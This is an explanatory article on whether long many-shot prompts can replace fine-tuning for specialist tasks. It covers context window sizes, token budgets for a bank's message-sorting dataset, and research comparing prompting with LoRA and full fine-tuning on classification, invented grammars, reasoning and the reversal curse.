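# Long prompts as an alternative to fine-tuning for specialist tasks, and the safety questions they raise

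## Two ways to fit a general model to a specialist task

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in response. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train these models on very large collections of writing, which produces general models that can each draft a letter, explain a contract or correct code. Many organisations want a model for a narrower task. A bank, for instance, may want to sort every customer message into one of 77 categories, such as "top up failed" and "lost or stolen card". A general model can already recognise a message about a lost card, but it has no information about the bank's own list of categories or how the bank's staff distinguish between similar ones.

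The bank can supply what is missing in two ways. It can fine-tune the model, which means changing the model itself by training it further on messages that staff have already sorted. Or it can leave the model unchanged and include the sorted messages in the prompt each time a new message comes in. Until a few years ago, prompting worked only with a small number of examples, because models could take in no more than a few pages at once. Current models can take in a couple of thousand pages, enough for many organisations to include everything they would otherwise have used for training. The following sections examine whether those organisations can then skip the training.

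### Changing the weights or changing the prompt

Models process text in units called tokens. Google's *Understand and count tokens* explains that a token can be a single character such as "z" or a whole word such as "cat", and that long words are split into several tokens. For Google's Gemini models, a token is about four characters, and 100 tokens equal 60 to 80 English words. At four characters per token, the message "My card was stolen on the train this morning" is about eleven tokens long.

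How a model processes those tokens depends on its weights, the numbers that training sets. Llama-2-7b, a small model from Meta, has about seven billion of them. The weights stay fixed once training ends, so sorting a million messages for the bank doesn't change them.

Fine-tuning resumes training on a much smaller, more specialised dataset. A computer runs one of the bank's sorted messages through the model, measures how far the model's answer is from the category that staff chose, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over thousands of messages. Afterwards the bank can send the model a new message without attaching examples, because the weights now encode what the model learned from them.

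Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, uses fewer resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Much of a model consists of large square tables of numbers. A table *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million of them. LoRA adds to *W* the product of two thin tables, *B* with 4,096 rows and 8 columns and *A* with 8 rows and 4,096 columns, so that the model computes with *W + BA*. Training changes only *B* and *A*, which together hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many as *W*. The width of 8 is adjustable, and a larger width gives the added weights more freedom but uses more resources.

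The other way uses the context window, the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Google's developer guide *Long context* compares it to short-term memory. Anything the model uses to answer must be either in its weights or in the context window, which holds the instructions, the data, the question, and usually the answer as the model generates it.

In in-context learning, a model picks up a task from the material in its window. The bank's prompt lists sorted messages, each with its category, and ends with the new message and a blank for its category. The model fills the blank by following the pattern. An input shown with its desired output is an example, also called a "shot" or "demonstration", and many-shot prompting means using hundreds or thousands of them. The model's weights don't change, so it loses the skill if the bank deletes the examples. For the same reason,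 the bank can use one general model for twenty tasks, with a different prompt for each. As Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, researchers have not settled how in-context learning works inside the model. It still works well enough that businesses and researchers use it widely.

Retrieval is a variant that keeps the prompt short. For each new message, a search program looks through all the sorted messages and puts only the most relevant in the prompt. BM25, one of the methods that Bertsch and colleagues tested, scores texts by the words they share with the query and counts rare words more than common ones. For a message about a stolen card, it would find earlier messages about cards and theft, and few about exchange rates. The same technique works on documents, where developers call it retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Retrieval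 leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it is an alternative to fine-tuning as well as to long prompts, but somebody has to build and maintain the search system.

### Three kinds of domain data

"Domain data" covers several things that a model may have to learn in different ways.

Labelled examples pair an input with the right output, such as a customer's message with its category, or a long conversation with a good summary. They show a task without explaining it, so nobody at the bank has to write down how a failed top-up differs from a pending one, as long as the difference is clear from the sorted messages.

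Reference documents, such as the bank's fee tables, account terms and list of branches, contain facts. The model has to find the right passage and use it correctly. There may be no pattern to learn, since knowing one fee does not help anyone guess the next.

Rules of style or procedure set out how the model should act. The bank might want replies to address customers by surname, and any message that mentions theft to reach a member of staff within the hour. A rule often fits in one sentence, but it is harder to apply it every time, including in cases its author did not foresee.

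Real projects mix rules, reference material and labelled examples. Google's best-known demonstration of long prompts had a Gemini model translate from English into Kalamang, a Papuan language with fewer than 200 speakers, using a 500-page grammar, a dictionary and about 400 sentences with their translations. The grammar is mostly rules, the dictionary is reference material, and the sentence pairs are labelled examples. A good result from such a mixture does not show which kind of material produced it, and success with one kind is weak evidence of success with another. For example, a model may learn from examples to sort messages very well and still misquote a fee.

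### The claim as an argument

Google tells developers that many-shot prompting has performed "similarly to models which were fine-tuned for a specific task", and recommends trying it where a model is not yet good enough to put into service. Bertsch and colleagues, who have no product to sell, call long prompts a strong alternative to both retrieval and fine-tuning, on the strength of experiments mostly with small models. The broader claim, that an organisation can use long prompts instead of custom fine-tuning, needs more than good accuracy. Set out in full, it rests on six premises:

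1. The data fits in the context window.
2. The model learns from the data in its prompt as well as it would from training on it.
3. It still does so when the prompt is at its full length.
4. The cost is acceptable.
5. The people who own the data can do the work themselves.
6. The result is no less safe.

If all six premises are true of a task, a long prompt can replace fine-tuning for that task. Each premise can be true of one task and false of another. The same bank could find that long prompts sort its messages well but are unsuitable for another job, where the material is too long or the volume of questions makes them too expensive. A general verdict on prompting versus fine-tuning would average over such cases, so it wouldn't help anyone choose between them for a particular task.

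The premises about learning and safety are comparisons between long prompts and fine-tuning, so establishing them requires running both methods on the same task. Safety is easier to overlook. Suppose bank staff had wrongly filed many complaints from one district as fraud. Those examples could bias the model's answers whether they were used in training or included in the prompt. The bank would want to know which method biases the answers more and which makes the fault easier to notice and undo. Examples of outright bad conduct may also damage the model's answers to unrelated questions.

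The premise about who does the work matters more to some organisations than to others. A bank with its own machine-learning engineers could have good reason to prefer prompts even without that premise. For a clinic with five staff, it may be decisive, because the realistic alternative to a long prompt is often no customised model at all.

### Does the data fit?

The premise about size is the simplest of the six to check, since it only requires counting tokens, but the answer has also changed the most. Llama-2, which Meta released in 2023, had a window of about 4,000 tokens. Google's guide gives 8,000 for earlier models generally, then 32,000 and 128,000 for later ones, and describes Gemini as the first to accept a million. In *What is a long context window?*, an explainer Google published at the launch of Gemini 1.5, Gartenberg called the feature an experimental breakthrough. By June 2024,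 all developers could use 2 million tokens, enough for more than 1.4 million words, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini 1.5 Pro now offers a 2M token context window for devs* (2024).

Other makers took longer to reach that size. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had a 400,000-token context window, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*.

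At the end of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer context windows of nearly the same size. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists 1 million tokens for all four current Claude models, from the most expensive, Fable 5.2, to the cheapest, Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 1,050,000 tokens for the model of that name, and TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), a software directory entry, gives the same figure for its November 2026 successor. Google Cloud's *Long context* describes a 1-million-token window as standard for Gemini, and Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* (2026) confirms it for one of the newest Gemini models.

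The largest window offered by these three companies has not grown since mid-2024, when Gemini 1.5 Pro offered 2 million tokens, and none of their current models matches it. More models now have a window of about a million tokens, including cheap ones meant for routine work such as sorting messages. Anyone whose data is ten times too large for these models can't count on the same companies' next ones to fit it.

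The advertised size also overstates the room for data. OpenAI sets aside 128,000 of GPT-6 Astra's tokens for output, which leaves 922,000 for input. Gemini 4 Argon has a window of 1,048,576 tokens, but the prompt, the model's reasoning and its answer all share it, according to 杨 (2026), *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*, a news item on the Chinese site DoNews. People who use a chat application instead of the API may get a smaller window. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists 1 million tokens for some models, 500,000 for several others and 200,000 for the rest.

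The bank's data is real and comes from Banking-77, a public research collection whose training set holds 10,003 customer messages, each labelled with one of 77 categories. Bertsch and colleagues measured the average length of an example, including the message, its category and the formatting around them, at 27.4 tokens, so the whole set comes to about 274,000 tokens. This figure is slightly low because the average leaves out the longest 1% of examples, and it would vary somewhat between models because they split text differently, but the set would still fall far short of filling a million-token window. The table shows how much of the set would have fitted in windows of various sizes, ignoring the little space needed for instructions and a one-line answer. For the two OpenAI models, it counts only the space left after setting aside 128,000 tokens for output.

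| Room for input (tokens) | Where it is found | Bank examples that fit | Average per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | Llama-2 (Bertsch and colleagues) | about 150 | 2 |
| 32,000 | later models (Google) | about 1,170 | 15 |
| 128,000 | later models (Google) | about 4,670 | 61 |
| 200,000 | Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | about 7,300 | 95 |
| 272,000 | GPT-5.2 (eWeek) | about 9,930 | 129 |
| 922,000 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | all 10,003 | 130 |

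With Llama-2, then, the bank could have shown two examples of each category, and fine-tuning or retrieval would have been the only way to use the rest. In GPT-6 Astra the complete set takes up 30% of the space for input. (It also sits just above 272,000 tokens, the point at which OpenAI starts to charge a higher rate, so fitting in the window and fitting the budget are separate matters.)

Like Banking-77, the four other sorting datasets that Bertsch and colleagues used would fit in a GPT-6 Astra prompt. They contain short labelled texts, on subjects from general-knowledge questions to commands for a voice assistant, and the same multiplication puts them between about 124,000 and 399,000 tokens. The sixth dataset, SAMSum, is too large. It consists of 14,732 chat conversations, each with a summary, at 167.9 tokens per example, or nearly 2.5 million tokens in total. GPT-6 Astra has room for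 about 5,500 of these examples. The length of each example therefore matters as much as the number, and a task that involves whole letters or reports will run out of space with far fewer examples than one that involves single sentences.

The length of documents and rules is easier to judge in pages than in tokens. Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, or 400 tokens a page. At that rate, a 50-page procedure manual takes 20,000 tokens and the 500-page Kalamang grammar takes around 200,000. An organisation's written rules for a single task would probably fit in a current context window, but reference collections have no natural limit on their size.

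A hospital's records can far exceed a model's context window. At 400 tokens a page, GPT-6 Astra's 922,000 tokens of input hold about 2,300 pages. A modest hypothetical hospital with 20,000 patients and ten pages on each would have 80 million tokens of text, nearly ninety times what fits. Recordings take up even more room. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, six minutes of video took more than 100,000 tokens.

Long prompts could still work for some of the hospital's tasks. A doctor with a question about one patient needs that patient's file, and even a 300-page file is only about 120,000 tokens. To write discharge letters in the hospital's style, a model needs perhaps a few hundred good letters to imitate. In both cases the task requires far less data than the hospital owns, and a person or a retrieval system can pick out what is needed.

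The premise fails when the task depends on the whole collection. If the hospital wants a model to predict which patients are likely to return within a month, based on patterns across all its past cases, any selection that fits in the window leaves out most of the evidence. Training has no such limit, because the computer processes the records a few at a time and updates the model's weights as it goes. Bertsch and colleagues conclude more generally that fine-tuning has the clear advantage when training data is unlimited and the window is not.

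## Learning a task from labelled examples

A current model can read all 10,003 of the bank's sorted messages in a prompt, but it may not learn as much from them as it would from training on them. Long prompts have mostly beaten LoRA when both used the same few thousand examples to sort short texts into many categories. Full fine-tuning on a much larger set has usually beaten long prompts. When the examples follow a hidden rule, fine-tuning has sometimes done better than long prompts with about a hundred examples. Most of this evidence comes from small open models, which researchers can afford to train themselves.

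### Unequal early comparisons

Researchers were comparing prompting with fine-tuning before long prompts came into use. By 2023, several studies had reported that prompted models coped better than fine-tuned ones with inputs unlike their examples. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* that most of these studies had prompted a very large model, such as GPT-3 with 175 billion weights, and fine-tuned a very small one, such as RoBERTa-large with 350 million. The difference in size alone could have produced the result.

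They repeated the comparison within one family of models, Meta's OPT, at seven sizes from 125 million to 30 billion weights, using the same 16 examples for fine-tuning and prompting. The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, or whether two questions mean the same thing. They were tested on familiar inputs and on unfamiliar ones from collections designed to catch shortcuts, such as assuming that sentences that share most of their words must agree. The two methods scored about the same on familiar inputs, and fine-tuning did as well or better on unfamiliar ones. In one test on unfamiliar inputs, a fine-tuned model with 6.7 billion weights roughly matched a prompted one with 30 billion.

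Part of that success depended on a choice that favoured fine-tuning. Training produces a series of slightly different versions of a model, and in the main comparison the researchers kept the version that scored best on the unfamiliar inputs. When they kept the version that scored best on the familiar inputs instead, only the largest models generalised well. The study also could not test as many examples as matter here, because OPT's window holds 2,048 tokens and 32 examples from one of the datasets were too many to fit.

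### Thousands of examples in the prompt

Bertsch and colleagues extended the comparison to thousands of examples in 2024. Their models had about 7 billion weights and included two versions of Llama-2 with context windows lengthened to 32,000 and 80,000 tokens. For each of the five sorting datasets, they filled the prompt with randomly chosen examples, restricted the model's answers to valid category names, and measured its accuracy on 250 held-back inputs. They averaged the results over ten random shuffles of the data.

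Going from 10 examples to 1,000 raised the accuracy of the 80,000-token Llama-2 by an average of 36.8 percentage points across the five classification tasks. On the bank data, the original Llama-2 reached at most 56.4% accuracy with randomly chosen examples, while the 80,000-token version reached 88.1%. Summaries of the SAMSum conversations also improved with more examples, up to at least 250.

Retrieving examples worked far better than choosing them at random when the prompt was short. With one example per prompt, using BM25 to pick it added 51.5 points on the bank data. With 1,500 examples the gain was 4.9 points, and at the longest lengths random choice was never more than 5 points behind retrieval on any dataset.

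Retrieval still had more data to draw on in this comparison, because the search program could choose from the whole training set for every message, while a random prompt held only the examples that fitted. This helped a lot. With retrieved examples, the original Llama-2 sorted 93.2% of the bank messages correctly in a window of only 4,000 tokens, more than the 80,000-token version did with random examples. On accuracy alone, a bank with a working search system would therefore have had no reason to switch to long random prompts. But those prompts need no search system, and because they stay the same for every message, the model's processing of them can be stored and reused.

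Bertsch and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 with an added classifier that could output only valid categories. With relatively few examples, prompting generally beat LoRA on the same model. On most datasets LoRA never caught up, even with more examples than the prompt could hold. Full fine-tuning did catch up, and on most datasets it gave the highest accuracy once it had far more examples than would fit in the context window. The exception was Clinic-150, a set of requests to a digital assistant in 151 categories, where neither kind of fine-tuning ever beat prompting with the same number of examples.

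*Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, used a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. It compared a prompt containing about 90,000 tokens of examples with LoRA trained on the same examples, and then with LoRA trained on all the available examples, about 5,000 to 20,000.

| Dataset | Categories | Examples in prompt | Long prompt | LoRA, same examples | LoRA, all examples |
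|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (questions) | 6 | 3,150 | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| TREC-fine (questions) | 50 | 3,000 | 88% | 83% | 89% |
| NLU (voice commands) | 68 | 3,450 | 89% | 82% | 87% |
| Banking-77 | 77 | 2,400 | 91% | 81% | 91% |
| Clinic-150 | 151 | 3,000 | 92% | 74% | 89% |
| Average | | | 91% | 83% | 90% |

With 250 test inputs per dataset, differences of one or two points could easily be chance, but the 18-point gap on Clinic-150 is too large to be chance. LoRA matched the prompt on the dataset with 6 categories and fell furthest behind on the one with 151. Bertsch and colleagues had seen the same tendency and suggested that a classifier with many categories needs more data. Three thousand examples spread over 151 categories come to about 20 each. The prompted model probably has a further advantage because it can already interpret the category names in its prompt, such as "lost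 or stolen card".

On this kind of task, then, a model learns as much from prompting as from LoRA training. The claim is weaker for full fine-tuning, which Xiao and colleagues did not test and which did better than prompting in most earlier comparisons when data was plentiful.

### How a model uses so many examples

Two mechanisms could explain why the thousandth example still helps. The model might combine all the examples into one general rule for telling the categories apart, which each new example would refine. Or it might look for the examples most like the new message and copy their category, so a larger collection would help because it is more likely to contain a close match. Bertsch and colleagues favour the second explanation.

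It relies on attention, the part of a language model that passes information between tokens. As the model processes a token, it scores the earlier tokens for relevance and takes in information from each in proportion to its score. For the bank's prompt, the process would go roughly as follows:

1. The model processes the sorted messages in order. By the time it reaches a category name, attention has linked that name to the message before it.
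2. The model reaches the new message, "My card was stolen on the train this morning", and the blank after it.
3. Attention gives high scores to earlier messages about stolen cards and low scores to those about exchange rates.
4. The categories attached to the high-scoring messages contribute most to the answer, so the model writes "lost or stolen card".

None of these steps requires the model to compare all the old messages with one another. Bertsch and colleagues prevented most of these comparisons to test whether they matter. Normally, a model can use every earlier example in the prompt when it processes the next one. They divided the examples into blocks and, for each example, limited the model to that example's own block, the two blocks before it and the first block in the prompt. The model could still use all the examples when it processed the new message. If it needed to build a rule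 from the whole set, accuracy should have fallen sharply.

With blocks of 50 examples, the model kept 95% of its normal accuracy on the bank data. With fewer than 10 per block, accuracy dropped to almost nothing, so an example needs some others near it. The researchers then added more blocks of the same size. Once blocks held about 10 examples, this raised accuracy dramatically, although no example had more neighbours than before. The gain must have come largely from the model having more examples to draw on when labelling the new message.

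This is good evidence against a rule that depends on comparisons across the whole prompt, but a rule could still depend on comparisons among fewer examples. With blocks of 50, an example can still draw on up to 199 others, or more than two for each of the bank's categories. A model could learn something general about the categories from those examples.

Xiao and colleagues also restricted the new message to the 30% of blocks that BM25 ranked as most relevant. Average accuracy across the five datasets was 90%, compared with 91% when every example was visible. Most of a long prompt can therefore be irrelevant to any one question, even if all of it is useful across many questions.

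These experiments all used sorting tasks, and the account seems to apply mainly to those. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, measured how much different tasks depend on similar examples. They removed the 10% of examples most like the test input, then separately the 10% least like it, and compared the scores:

ratio = (score without the least similar examples) ÷ (score without the most similar examples)

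They averaged this ratio over seven prompt lengths, from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. If a model scores 88% without the least similar examples and 80% without the most similar, the ratio is 1.1, which means the similar examples contributed more to its score. A ratio near 1 means that similarity made little difference.

Sorting tasks had high ratios, while summarising, mathematics and nearly all the reasoning puzzles had ratios close to 1. Removing similar examples might also have removed the only examples of the right category, so Zou and colleagues tried replacing the similar examples with dissimilar ones from the same category and found the same pattern.

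The tasks also differed in how much they gained from longer prompts. Across eleven open models, accuracy on sorting rose steadily with more examples, while summarising improved more slowly. Translation and several kinds of reasoning showed no clear trend. Mathematics improved only when the examples included worked solutions and the model was strong. An organisation therefore can't assume that a result on customer messages will hold for a task where each answer has to be worked out afresh.

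### Choosing and ordering the examples

If attention picks out the relevant examples in a prompt, choosing them carefully should matter less as the prompt grows. Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, tested this on larger models: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B. They used 18 datasets covering translation, summarising, reasoning and classification. They compared random selection with four other methods: choosing the examples most like the question, choosing the most varied examples, choosing only hard examples, and arranging examples from easy to hard.

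Careful methods of choosing examples beat random choice by a statistically significant margin in fewer than 15% of the combinations of model, dataset and method. Choosing similar examples did so in 5 of 54 cases. On the bank data, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 87.8% with random examples and 88.6% with the best of the other methods. Selection helped most often in sorting, where choosing varied examples made a significant difference in 6 of 15 cases, so it may still be worth trying there.

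Baek and colleagues suggest that random choice does so well because it already captures most of a dataset's variety. They represented each example as a point in space, with similar examples close together, and measured how much of the full dataset's spread a random selection covered. In almost every dataset, 64 examples covered more than 80% of it, so a larger selection or a more carefully chosen one can add little variety.

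The same study tested whether generated examples could help organisations that have too few real ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 3,000 new examples for each task in imitation of the real ones and rated their quality, and the researchers added the higher-rated half to the prompt. The model's average score rose from 65.0% to 69.6% on reasoning and from 53.9% to 56.0% on sorting. Used alone, the generated examples led to lower scores than the real ones. Scores also fell when prompts were very full.

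The order of examples can matter far more than their selection. Bertsch and colleagues found that random reordering mattered less in longer prompts, changing fewer than half as many answers with 1,000 examples as with 10. But when they grouped 1,169 examples by category, so that each category formed an unbroken run of about eight, the version of Llama-2 with a 32,000-token context window lost 25.7 points of accuracy on Clinic-150. They conclude that an example is more useful when examples from other categories are nearby, which fits the finding that very small blocks fail.

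Strictly alternating the labels can be even worse. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3 8B sort pairs of whole numbers below 100 under two meaningless labels, "Baz" and "Rud". When the label switched with every example, the model gave each pair it was asked to label whichever label was next in turn, even if the prompt had already shown that pair with the other label. Longer repeating patterns had little or no effect.

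Records exported from a database are often sorted by category, so a bank that pasted them straight into a prompt could lose much of the benefit of the examples without noticing. Shuffling the records first is an easy way to avoid this.

The researchers also used the number task to compare prompting with fine-tuning, giving both methods the same examples in the same order. Each pair's label depended on which side of a straight line it fell, and the researchers could set the line's angle. Fine-tuned and prompted models learned at similar speeds and reached similar accuracy on new pairs, but they made different mistakes. The prompted model was biased towards the line that separates pairs whose first number is larger from pairs whose second number is larger, even when the true line ran at another angle. Fine-tuning weakened this bias.

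A model's original training includes many comparisons of which number is larger. The bank's equivalent would be a category that staff use in an unusual way, such as filing cards that arrive late under "lost". A prompted model may favour the ordinary meaning for longer than a fine-tuned one. Nobody has shown this for the bank's data, and assigning two labels on a grid of numbers is very different from sorting messages into 77 categories. Still, the possibility is a reason to check the unusual categories separately and not rely on overall accuracy.

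### Tasks where fine-tuning learns more

In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) compared full fine-tuning with prompting on 18 open models of up to 13 billion weights. They tested the models on invented languages to remove the help that models get from ordinary language. Each invented language consists of strings of symbols generated by a hidden grammar, so no model can have seen it before and the symbols carry no useful meaning.

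A model passed the test if it gave a higher probability to a correct new string than to one with a single mistake. Scores ran from 0.5, which is guessing, to 1, which is perfect. With enough training strings, such as 512, fine-tuning brought every model above 0.99. With prompts of up to 32 examples, the average score for a model family ranged from 0.59 for Llama-3 to 0.78 for Qwen. When both methods had the same number of examples, fine-tuning scored higher in most models, and its lead grew with more examples. In a few models, including Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, prompting came close.

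The lead disappeared when the test strings came from a slightly different grammar, and both methods coped only with the grammar nearest to the one they had learned. Prompting was also more sensitive to the choice of symbols, and did worst with tokens that were rare in the models' original training data. That is a point in favour of fine-tuning for an organisation whose data is full of unusual product codes.

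These results seem to contradict those on customer messages. Ghosh and colleagues trace many disagreements in the field to unfair set-ups, such as unequal numbers of examples or only a single pass of training through the data. They explain the results of Bertsch and colleagues differently, saying that prompting preserves a model's general understanding of language while fine-tuning partly erases it. That understanding helps a great deal with messages about stolen cards but hardly at all with an invented grammar.

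It can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning also beat prompting on familiar inputs when Ghosh and colleagues tested ordinary English sentences. But those tasks had only two or three possible answers, and LoRA had already matched prompting on TREC, which has only six categories. The experiments suggest that prompting does best when there are many categories with meaningful names and few examples of each, and that fine-tuning does best when there are few possible answers or the pattern is unlike anything the model has learned.

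Labels produced by a hidden calculation are an extreme case of an unfamiliar pattern. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) tested a task in which the model reads a string of twenty 0s and 1s and writes "Even" or "Odd" for each digit, depending on how many 1s have appeared so far. Google's Gemma 2 27B reached perfect accuracy after fine-tuning on about 100 examples. Without fine-tuning, and with 300 examples in its prompt, it got fewer than 2% of the strings completely right. The larger Gemini 1.5 Pro got about 20% completely right with 100 examples.

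Looking up similar examples doesn't help here, because two strings that differ only in their first digit have different answers at every position. The prompts also contained no instructions, although a user who knew the rule could have written it down. The result therefore matters most for tasks whose rule the organisation can't put into words, which is often why it has collected examples.

### Training a model to learn from its prompt

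Fine-tuning and prompting can also be combined. Bornschein and colleagues fine-tuned models on prompts that already contained examples, so that the training taught both the task and how to use examples of it. They also put examples in the prompt during testing. They compared this with each method alone on 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles that were difficult for the models of 2022. The table gives average accuracy. For prompting alone, they tried various numbers of examples and kept the best result.

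| Model and method | 30 examples available | About 150 available |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B, prompt only | 64.6% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B, fine-tuning only | 62.6% | 72.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B, both | 72.3% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompt only | 72.8% | 76.6% |

With 30 examples, prompting and fine-tuning performed about equally well. With 150, fine-tuning had improved by ten points while prompting had not improved, much as Zou and colleagues' findings on reasoning would suggest. Combining the two worked better than either alone, and with 150 examples it lifted Gemma above Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was considerably stronger when both models relied on prompts alone. This didn't require long prompts, because the first example in the prompt brought most of the benefit and there was little or no further gain beyond about five. Using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning made hardly any difference.

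When translating from English into Kurdish and Bemba, however, the combination was only slightly better than prompting, and when translating into English, any fine-tuning made the results slightly worse. Bornschein and colleagues suspect that the models relied mostly on skills from their original training, which a few hundred sentences could not improve and might disrupt.

An organisation that adopts this method still has to fine-tune a model for each task, so the results are evidence against the claim that long prompts can replace fine-tuning. They show that training on examples can give a model something that putting the same examples in a prompt does not, at least at this size.

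Another approach moves the training to the company that supplies the model. In *You Only Fine-tune Once*, He, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral 7B on 30 datasets to learn from long prompts in general, then gave it prompts for 14 datasets it had not trained on. Ordinary training on prompts has the model predict only the last answer, but they had it predict the answer to every example. A prompt with 1,000 examples therefore gives the model 1,000 predictions to learn from, the first made with no earlier examples and the last with 999.

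On the bank data, the trained model scored 89.8% from its prompt, compared with 91.2% for a copy of Mistral fine-tuned on that data. On Clinic-150, the scores were 97.5% and 97.8%. The gap also averaged less than one point for answering questions and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. If the supplier does this training once, a customer can come within a point or two of custom fine-tuning with a prompt alone.

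The improvement over a model without the extra training is harder to judge. On the bank data, He and colleagues report 55.8% for Mistral 7B with a long prompt and no extra training. Bertsch and colleagues got 86.8% from a slightly earlier version of the same model when they restricted its answers to valid category names. Part of the gain from training may therefore come from learning to answer in the right form, which an organisation can often enforce more easily without training.

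A stricter test of whether the skill is general was to remove all the sorting tasks from the 30 training datasets. The resulting model sorted messages worse than the untrained one when the prompt held fewer than 200 examples, but significantly better when it held more. It had evidently learned something about using long prompts that carried over to a new kind of task.

The choice of examples matters during this sort of training, though it matters little in a long prompt for an ordinary model. *Contrast Matters* (2026) covers four open models and eight test sets in translation, database queries and related tasks. Models trained with random examples in their prompts gained little when a later prompt contained examples closely related to the input. Models trained with similar examples did worse on inputs with no close match in the prompt, and tended to copy an answer from the prompt whether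 or not it was right. Mixing similar and dissimilar examples during training avoided both problems.

### Evidence from larger models

Larger models may need fewer examples. Bertsch and colleagues ran a small test on two of the strongest models of 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, with between 50 and 3,000 examples from Clinic-150. Accuracy rose but levelled off early. Some of the early gain came from learning which category names were allowed, since the models' output wasn't restricted to valid names. The number of invalid names kept falling after accuracy stopped rising. A list of the 151 names might have achieved part of the same effect in far fewer tokens.

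The test shows that making a prompt longer soon stops helping much on a simple task. It did not include fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether training would have helped more. It was also a single run on one dataset, and both models are now more than two years old.

The closest thing to a recent comparison is for translation from English into Efik and Ibibio, two related languages of southern Nigeria. *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation* (2026) includes scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash with up to 250 retrieved examples in its prompt, and for Google's open model Gemma 3 27B after LoRA training on 1,012 sentence pairs. The scores, out of 100, measure how closely the characters and words of a translation match those of a human one.

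For Ibibio, Gemini scored 25.0 with no examples, slightly below the fine-tuned Gemma's 26.4 with none, and 34.2 with 250 examples. For Efik, Gemini scored 31.3 with no examples, already above the fine-tuned Gemma's 27.3, and reached 35.4 with examples. Many organisations could realistically choose between a good general model with a long prompt and a smaller fine-tuned model, and here the general model did better. However, the two methods were tested on different models, a flaw that Mosbach and colleagues identified in 2023. The researchers couldn't avoid this because Gemini 2.5 Flash does not allow LoRA training through its API.

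A search of the recent literature found no study that compares prompting with fine-tuning on a current leading model using the same examples. It is therefore unknown whether prompting teaches these models as much as fine-tuning would, even on sorting tasks, where prompting works best with small models. A bank whose supplier offers fine-tuning could test this on its own messages by setting aside a few hundred, using the rest as examples for both methods, and comparing the errors each method makes on the held-back messages, category by category.

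## Learning new facts, rules and procedures

Sorted messages help a model because a new message usually resembles some of the old ones. Resemblance doesn't help when the model has to look up a fact in a fee table. If a customer asks which account costs £4 a month, the model has to find the right line and may have to read it backwards, from the fee to the account. Ghosh and colleagues compare prompting to an open-book exam and fine-tuning to a closed-book one, and the comparison suits facts well.

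Models have used new facts more flexibly when the source text was in the prompt than after plain fine-tuning on the same text. The evidence is more mixed for rules. Fine-tuning tends to work better when a model has to infer a rule from many examples, but even strong models often break rules that are stated in full in the prompt.

### The reversal curse

Suppose a model's training data includes the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" (the director and the film are both invented). After training, the model can usually complete the sentence when given her name, but it often fails to name her when asked who directed the film. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2024) called this failure to reverse learned statements the reversal curse. A model has little trouble answering the question when the same sentence is in its prompt.

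The likely reason is that training adjusts the weights to make each token more probable after the ones before it. Training on this sentence makes "the director of" more probable after "Daphne Barrington", but does little to make "Daphne Barrington" more probable after the film's title. When the sentence is in the prompt, attention can match the title in the question to the title in the sentence and pick up the name just before it.

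A bank that fine-tuned a model on its fee table could have the same problem. The model might answer "What does the Harbour account cost?" correctly and fail on "Which account costs £4 a month?", and staff who tested only the first form of the question would not notice the failure.

### A comparison with invented facts

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two methods on invented facts that no model could have seen before. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, a mid-sized Google model from 2024, on the facts or pasted them into its prompt, then asked both versions the same questions. They measured the probability the model assigned to each possible answer, without showing it the list, and counted the most probable as its choice.

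The first experiment used the fictional celebrities from the original work on the reversal curse, in a training set of 3,600 examples. For one group of celebrities, the name always came before the description, while for another group the order varied. Each test question gave a description from the first group and four possible names, so guessing would score about 25%.

The model scored close to 100% with the whole set in its prompt, but close to zero after fine-tuning, which is worse than guessing. The fine-tuned model always preferred names it had seen at the end of training sentences, and those names were wrong for this test. It had learned which names tend to follow a description, but not who each description referred to.

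Prompting also beat fine-tuning with nonsense words, but by less than it had with the celebrities. The researchers wrote a hundred comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", repeated each comparison in ten training examples, and tested whether the model knew that glon are less dangerous than femp. The nonsense words may have been part of the difficulty. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, the prompted model's score fell considerably, and Ghosh and colleagues found that prompting suffers most with rare tokens.

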